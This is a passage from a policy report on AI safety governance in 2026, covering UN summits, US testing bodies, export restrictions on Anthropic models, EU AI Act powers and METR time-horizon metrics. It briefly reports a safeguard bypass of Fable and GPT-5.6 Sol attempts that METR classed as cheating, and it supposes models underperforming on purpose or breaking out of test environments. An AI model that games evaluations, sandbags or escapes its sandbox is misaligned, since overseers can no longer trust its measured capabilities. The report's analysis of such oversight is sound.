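Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit called for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of processors. That would help institutes like Kenya's run their own tests.

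A year is enough time to agree on a short text. Guterres suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Independent oversight is much less likely within a year because it would need inspectors, access to models and the consent of the countries where developers build them. The United States has just opposed a UN panel that can only write reports. The other main obstacle is the divide between the United States and China, which was widening, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

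### Whether repeated meetings achieve anything

Supporters of these meetings can point to new methods. After the pilot's scores diverged, the institutes agreed on their instructions to the model before starting the cybersecurity tests in the second exercise. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says that this sped up the review and made the comparison more robust. The teams could do this because they had already seen one another's code, and engineers who have repaired a test together will presumably contact one another sooner when a model misbehaves. The shared report might also not exist without the Bletchley Park summit, and the Seoul summit led to the network within six months.

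Critics answer that three years of summit declarations have created almost no duties. No government has to delay a model, report an incident or admit an inspector because of anything it signed. Governments can also sign declarations instead of acting at home. The most widely signed texts have generally contained the weakest commitments, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of success.

Some summits led to concrete work, which the critics overlook, although they are right about the declarations. The Bletchley summit assigned a report to a named chair. At Seoul, companies were given a document to publish by the next summit, and about a dozen eventually did so, although several missed the date. The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration assigned few such tasks, and it is hard to find any results from them. A government preparing for a summit should therefore spend less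 effort on polishing the communiqué's language and more on including one task with an owner and a deadline. For the Paris Call, an obvious candidate is the shared repository, which one institute could be running within months.

Joint testing is the better starting point for a new centre. Two full-time engineers would cost about $700,000 a year at the American rates used earlier, or under 4% of the budget for a centre that does fifteen evaluations. The centre should ask to run at least one model itself, keep the code afterwards and publish its own interpretation of the results.

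## Turning findings into warnings and decisions

The network has never had to decide from its joint tests whether a company may release a model, but a national centre that finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model has to act, often within days. The options below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and each needs more legal authority and better evidence than the one before.

| Step | What it needs in law | What evidence it needs |
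|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developer | Only the testing agreement | A result the developer can reproduce, with the model version, settings and logs |
| Notice to other agencies | Permission to share, and cleared recipients for secret findings | An early result, if the testers say how sure they are |
| Public report | Authority to publish, and rules on trade secrets and classified material | A method and a baseline that outsiders can judge |
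| Recommendation on release | An official with a duty to answer | A comparison with models already on sale, and an estimate of the harm |
| Purchasing ban | Procurement or security rules for the government's own systems | A link between the flaw and the government's use of the product |
| Delay or withdrawal | A statute | Findings that would hold up before a judge |

A private report should set a deadline for the developer's reply. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days before they publish a flaw, but a developer should reply within days to a report of a jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a model. Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to share the results of its classified tests with developers only "as appropriate".

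Warning other agencies matters most when the danger is to somebody else's computers. The same order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws and prioritise repairs. If a centre's tests showed that a model could break into a common hospital system, the centre could report the flaw to the clearinghouse. Those who receive such reports also need staff to act on them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which can order civilian agencies to repair their systems, has lost a third of its staff under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

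Deciding whether to recommend a model's release takes judgement as well as test scores. If a new model can plan a cyberattack but three models already on sale can do the same, holding back the new one protects few people. Testers therefore have to report how much the new model adds to the existing risk, and someone with authority has to weigh that against the drawbacks of delaying its release.

A purchasing ban is easier to impose than its place in the table suggests, because a government needs little extra authority to control its own devices. Australia removed DeepSeek's products from government systems in February 2025, seven months before CAISI published its first study of the company's models. But a government's reasons for a ban must match the purpose of the legal power it uses. When the Pentagon used its supply chain label against Anthropic in their contract dispute, a federal judge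 found this to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, though the litigation continued.

The power to withdraw a model is of little use once its weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Any power over open models therefore has to apply before publication, when it faces more legal obstacles. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. It is also unclear whether American courts would treat model weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

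A centre does not have to follow every step in order. An imminent danger may justify going straight to the last step, and a minor flaw may need only the first.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026 CAISI could take the third step by itself. On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and that CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

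The reason was that officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker do the same, and a foreign intelligence service could use a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to steal.

That justifies withholding some details, but not stopping every report. CAISI's best-known studies concerned DeepSeek's open models, which any foreign service can download and test. The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave scores and methods without instructions for an attack. A centre can usually publish its main finding and withhold the prompts, the logs and the names of unrepaired flaws.

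Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let publication resume. His office published the letter on 30 June in a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd did not dispute the security concern, and he praised the NSA's expertise. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work side by side, and CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible".

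The request was modest, and the official reason for the pause soon weakened. If the pause was meant to last while agencies carried out the order, it should have ended around 1 August, when the order's last deadlines fell. Yet on 13 August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, was still asking the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. On 8 November *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

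Publication has since resumed at least in part. NIST now lists new guidance from the centre and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August. Some of this may have appeared after the Associated Press story. There is no clear sign of a new public assessment of an American frontier model. If that pattern holds, the government will inform the public about flaws in Chinese models, while information about flaws in American models will come mainly from the companies that sell them.

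A founder can guard against this by writing a publication rule into the centre's mandate. The rule might require a short public summary of each evaluation within 60 days of a model's release. A minister could postpone a summary for a stated security reason, but only for a fixed period. The centre would publish the number of summaries postponed, so that people could learn that publication had stopped without relying on a leak.

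### The unpublished framework

Both the rules and the results of the August testing framework are secret. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not give a starting date. The White House had still not published the document when CBS News looked into it on 10 September.

By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued two departments and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The suit, filed on 1 September, sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished at the speed but considered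 the framework only "very partly" revealed.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November Cairncross's office wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, but secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because a developer could know which official decides, how long the decision may take and how to object without learning anything about the questions.

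The secrecy also affects other governments. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters greatly to UK AISI because its early access to American models depends on the developers' consent. If the framework, which UK AISI has never seen, restricts that access, the institute could lose much of its work.

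### The June withdrawals

In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

An export law could have this effect because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Once Commerce required a licence for the two models, a single unlicensed conversation with a foreign customer in Ohio could break the law. An online service with hundreds of millions of users cannot verify every user's nationality in an evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos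 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies that sell to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. The letter relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

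The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's explanation quoted in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned of the researchers' report, but that the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of program files and fix any flaws. The company also said it had confirmed that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

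The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about what the model did than about what to compare it with. Withdrawing Fable removed very little danger if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the danger could have been much greater if the method also worked on harder targets. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first view, and the government never published evidence for the second.

The department withdrew its restriction in a letter of 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. In the letter, the department wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned gradually from 1 July, and Anthropic said it could release Mythos to American organisations.

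OpenAI had meanwhile previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had told OpenAI it could release the model broadly.

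### Licensing or an emergency measure

Despite the order's disclaimer, Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, argues that the administration created a licensing system, including in the title of his Lawfare article. In practice, he says, the government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets early access, and affects when a company can release the model to everyone. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the steps do so together. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic have strong reasons to treat a government "request" as mandatory.

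Conner also worries about how a president could use such a system. Because the rules for choosing trusted partners are secret, a government could give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. It could also hold up one company's model while a better-connected competitor launched. He does not claim that either has happened.

Other critics focus on the lack of rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release. It also suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Allies of the administration have denied that the dispute played a role.

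The June action can be defended as a proportionate emergency measure. If a model lets an attacker find flaws faster than hospitals and banks can repair them, a two-month hearing comes too late. Congress had given the government no power designed for this situation, so Commerce used one it already had. Just Security concedes that the department may have no alternative to such private letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. The restriction also ended in less than three weeks, after the government and Anthropic had worked on the models' security. Even Conner's think tank says that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar.

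This defence is reasonable for the decision to act, but weaker for the measure Commerce chose. A proportionate measure should be no broader than the danger requires. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to block the reported method within 48 hours, or to suspend the model's cybersecurity functions while leaving the rest running. Nothing public shows that it tried either. The company says that outside groups, including UK AISI and the American government, had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. This testing does not prove the model was safe, but officials should have had to explain why one new report outweighed it.

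The emergency argument hardly applies to GPT-5.6. Nobody has publicly identified a flaw in the model that required a limited launch, yet OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing it widely. Conner's description therefore fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. The swift withdrawal could have been an exception, but a second company waited for clearance two weeks later, which looks like the start of a practice.

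This arrangement still differs from an ordinary licensing system. No general law requires a developer to apply, and a company willing to take the risk could probably release a model without asking. The Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what would happen if the 30-day testing period ended while the testers and the developer still disagreed. A proper licensing law would specify this.

### What the EU has written into law

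In the European Union, anyone can read the equivalent powers in the AI Act. Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and all of the Commission's powers below have been in force since 2 August 2026:

- **Information.** The Commission can demand documents from a developer. It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline.
- **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through an interface or to the source code.
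- **Measures.** It can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A "request" to withdraw a model under the Act has force because the developer can be fined for ignoring it. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

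Developers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. Because companies replace their models quickly, this extension mainly covers older products.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. American export control law gives developers much less recourse, because it exempts most decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the June letter violated the Constitution, but such a case is harder to win. Executive Order 14409 would not have helped, because it states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

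The European procedure is fairer on paper but slower. If the Commission had to request documents, assess them, test the model and hear the developer, it would struggle to act on the evening it learned of a dangerous jailbreak. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them, or use them well.

### Rules against arbitrary decisions

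A government can act quickly and still follow rules if it writes them before an emergency. Five rules would have addressed most of the complaints about what happened in June.

Before testing a model, officials should record which results would justify a delay. The agency can keep the threshold secret if it deposits a dated copy with an inspector or a court. No list will cover every danger, so officials also need a way to act on unexpected findings. Any such action should have a shorter time limit and require a fuller explanation.

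The order should include written reasons that name the model version, the finding, the harm officials expect and the milder measures they considered. The developer's staff with security clearance can read the classified part. Written reasons help the government too. It could have answered suspicions about the Pentagon dispute more easily if Commerce had explained why it acted against Fable and not against GPT-5.5.

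A developer appealing a restriction needs a judge or a small panel with security clearance who can hear the case within days, while the restriction stays in force. An ordinary lawsuit would probably have outlasted the June restriction, which lasted 18 days. The judge or panel should be able to narrow an order as well as cancel it.

**Time limits.** A restriction should lapse unless officials renew it. For example, the first period could last 14 days, and renewal could require testers who did not make the original finding to reproduce it. The June restriction would then have ended on the 26th unless other testers had confirmed Amazon's result. That would have saved Anthropic only four days, but it would have required a second check of the evidence.

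Once the developer has fixed the flaw, the government loses most of its reason for secrecy. It could publish a summary within 90 days of lifting a restriction, leaving out anything that would still help attackers. In the June case, the deadline would have been 28 September.

A minister can adopt the first, second and fifth rules without new legislation, although a successor could drop them. A binding appeal and automatic expiry need a statute. Anthropic, which lost its models for 18 days, said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Conner, one of the sharpest critics of the government's action, also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

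## Judging whether the body keeps up

A centre can follow all of these rules and still spend its time on last year's models. Its annual report is unlikely to show this, because almost any organisation can list the meetings it held and the guidance it published. An auditor or legislator needs a few figures that are hard to produce without keeping up with current models.

### Five measures and how to game them

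| Measure | How a body can game it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a model's release to a finished evaluation | Run a short, easy test, or never finish the hard ones | Unfinished evaluations included in the average; staff hours spent on each |
| Share of leading models tested before release | Treat only the developers that volunteered as "leading" | A list of models drawn up by someone else; days of access |
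| Share of findings fixed | Report many trivial flaws | Separate figures for serious flaws, confirmed by a new test |
| Share of recommendations answered | Collect polite agreement | The share carried out, as judged by an auditor |
| Problems missed that others found | Declare them out of scope | A public log of flaws, whoever found them |

Evaluations take time even for practised testers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its standard evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which should take a day, but broken tasks and checks for cheating extend this to at least one or two weeks. METR also lists recent models it has not measured, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. A body that did not disclose such gaps would look faster than it was. For example, if a centre has finished three evaluations in 14, 20 and 30 days, and two more are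 still open after 100 and 160 days, the median is 20 days for the finished evaluations but 30 days for all five.

A test before release can also be less independent than it appears. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with generous access, including to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. The evaluation would still count in full towards the second measure, so an auditor should also ask who had final say over the published account.

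The British government has given Parliament a version of the third measure without figures. In a written answer of 27 March 2026, a minister said that UK AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release. The answer does not say how many vulnerabilities were found in total or how many remain open, so readers cannot work out what share was fixed.

Counting an agency's answers to recommendations is easy but can mislead, because the answers don't show how many recommendations it will carry out. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, so it answered all 13 and fully accepted 54%.

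The fifth measure is the hardest to game because outsiders hold half the data. It also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws everyone has missed, using ecologists' method for counting animals. If the centre finds n₁ flaws in a model, outsiders find n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if the centre finds 20, outsiders find 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The two groups have found 25 between them, so they have missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the groups search independently, but both tend to find the easy flaws first.

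The figure also depends on how hard outsiders look. A centre whose models nobody else examines will have a perfect record.

### The cost of delay: an example

For example, Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence law orders a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. President Trump signed the law on 18 December 2025. The framework is due on 1 June 2027, 530 days after the signing, and the first assessments are due by 1 January 2028, 744 days after it.

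By early December 2026, 352 days into that period, four American companies had released at least ten leading models:

- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5
- OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6
- Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4
- xAI: Grok 4.3

This count is low because it leaves out cheaper versions, several of the autumn's updates and restricted models such as Mythos. At the same rate, the companies will have released about 15 leading models by the time the framework is due and 21 by the deadline for the first assessments.

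METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of how much models have improved, which the number of releases does not measure. It is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a delay of T days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days. Its earlier estimate, covering 2019 to 2025, was about seven months (213 days). The table uses both estimates.

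| Delay | Days | Growth if d = 130.8 | Growth if d = 213 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day test window | 30 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Quarterly committee | 91 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Yearly conference | 365 | 6.9 times | 3.3 times |
| Section 1533 framework | 530 | 17 times | 5.6 times |
| First assessments | 744 | 52 times | 11 times |

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured time horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the faster trend continues, a leading model could do tasks of about 83 hours (two working weeks) when the framework is due, and about 258 hours (more than six working weeks) by the deadline for the first assessments.

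These extrapolations run well past what anyone can measure reliably. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In November its researchers were still reporting rapid progress that was getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

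The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the faster doubling time changed by 10% in either direction, the horizons would grow by a factor of between 13 and 23 before the framework's due date.

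The measure also covers a narrow range of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they indicate little about biology or judgement in combat. A 50% success rate would be far too low for a weapon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 17-fold rise in task length therefore doesn't make a model 17 times as capable or dangerous.

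*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism, comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If real work is the better guide, the growth figures in the table are too high for most of what the Pentagon does with AI.

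Even on the slower trend, though, the framework has to cover models several times further along than those Congress had in mind. Procedures can still work for those models, but thresholds or test questions fixed in 2026 would be badly out of date.

The 30-day window is the only delay in the table short enough for the findings to describe current models. It is also tight, because running the tests takes one or two weeks, which leaves little time to interpret the results. The quarterly committee may be slower than the table suggests, because it meets every 91 days but won't necessarily reach a decision each time.

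### What auditors have found

Auditors have reviewed several of the American bodies and most often found that the work had no one in charge, no staff or no enforced deadline.

The clearest case is DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) examined the office's staff cuts of May 2025. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year, an average of almost four for each of its roughly 45 remaining staff, compared with fewer than two before the cuts. The officers who assess the programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. They also lost normal access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

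The officers also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for buying weapons. GAO relied heavily on interviews with people who had seen colleagues lose their jobs, so their accounts are probably somewhat pessimistic, but that does not affect the ratio of programmes to staff.

GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for lawmakers, including whether to write middle-tier programmes explicitly into the office's legal remit, according to Military Times (2026). Congress had also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not reported by May 2026.

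In an earlier review, in November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's chief AI office was overdue with both a department-wide AI policy and a plan for carrying out its strategy. As a result, other offices were unsure what it was responsible for, and its role became confused with the chief information officer's. The inspector general recommended a plan that would lead to performance measures. The department produced the plan in response, which suggests that the review itself acted as a deadline.

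In June 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General began checking which of its AI recommendations were still open (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). The check covers five earlier reports, including the 2024 review and a classified one on Maven. No results appear to be public yet. The AI office writes rules for others, but a separate audit, reported by MeriTalk, found that it had not put several required controls on Advana, a data platform it runs that draws on 437 other systems.

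Civilian agencies have similar gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, along with 44 contracts and agreements. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, because no policy required it to. One office could therefore forget to ask for good testing terms that another had already negotiated. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, but the finding that no policy required agencies to collect lessons does not depend on which purchases GAO picked.

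In a study that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general found that clinical staff had AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created "risks for patient safety", FedScoop reported. GAO had already recommended that the department update its inventory of AI uses, and later told Congress that the department had not done so. An overseer cannot know what share of systems it has checked without a current list of them.

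Britain has less to report so far. In an AI strategy published in August 2026, the National Audit Office promised independent assurance over how public bodies use AI. It does not appear to have reviewed UK AISI, an obvious candidate because it has more public money than any comparable centre.

The pacing problem also affects auditors. GAO's study of purchases took 18 months, and the newest contract in it was 14 months old when the study was published. That delay matters little for a finding about missing policies, but it would leave a finding about what models can do badly out of date. Auditors should therefore examine the body's procedures and records, and leave testing the models to technical reviewers.

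### Four ways to keep a body current

**End dates** force legislators to reconsider a law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons into law, it should consider letting them expire after one or two years. That would be too short for section 1533. With a one-year limit, the section would expire before the framework was due. With a two-year limit, it would expire two weeks before the deadline for the first assessments.

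An end date on the body has more drawbacks than one on its rules. Good staff start looking for other jobs in the final year, and a company that dislikes the body can wait for it to expire. A busy legislature may also let a useful body lapse because it didn't find time to vote on renewal. It is usually better to make the body permanent, put the end date on its detailed rules, and keep the old rules in force for a few months if the new ones are late.

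**Standards set outside statute** can change without a legislative vote. The American programme for checking cryptographic products uses such standards. Taylor points out that NIST has run the programme since 1995, and that federal purchasing created the market for products that pass. He wants agencies to buy AI on similar terms, with evidence of which limits the tester checked, the method used and how uncertain the results are.

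The cryptography programme also shows that giving a body the power to revise a standard does not ensure that the body will revise it. NIST replaced the underlying standard in 2001 and did not replace it again until 2019. Fast revision also carries a political risk, because officials who can update a standard quickly can also weaken it quickly. They should therefore have to publish each change with the reason for it.

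**Regular briefings** cost relatively little. If two people spend two weeks preparing each one, quarterly briefings cost about $108,000 a year at the staff rate used earlier, or just over half a percent of the $19.5 million budget for a small testing centre. The section 1533 team must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone. Basumallik and colleagues propose that the Pentagon also tell Congress whenever it extends a waiver for an autonomous weapon beyond the period it first announced.

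But briefings take up testers' time, and legislators hear most of them in private. An agency can also miss the deadline, as DOT&E did. Congress can withhold part of an office's money until a report arrives, but that does little to help if the office is late because it has too few staff. To keep briefings short, a committee could ask the three questions Taylor wants published evaluations to answer: what a system does reliably, where it fails, and how much remains unmeasured.

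**Capability triggers** start a review when models reach a certain level of capability, regardless of the date. Executive Order 14409 already uses a capability threshold to decide which models it covers, and a legislature could use one to decide when to reopen a body's rules. This approach addresses the pacing problem most directly, but it works only if people can agree that a model has reached the threshold.

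METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to tie a review to a test result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A rule that called for a review at 24 hours would have taken effect only under the second method. Whoever writes a trigger has to fix the scoring method in advance and name the person who decides disputed results. The trigger also needs a date by which the review happens regardless, in case the tests fail to detect the change or a model underperforms on purpose.

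A trigger can also go off too often. If it were set to every doubling of METR's time horizon, it would reopen the rules almost three times a year on the faster trend. Developers plan training runs months ahead, so they could not know which rules their next model would face. Testers would lose testing time to rewriting procedures.

Frequent revision also makes it harder to track whether anything is improving. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so it could not directly compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. A centre can reduce this problem by running a few older models on every new version of a test. It can also change its ordinary rules on a fixed date each year, and keep triggers for earlier changes for the few capabilities that cannot wait, such as breaking out of a test environment.
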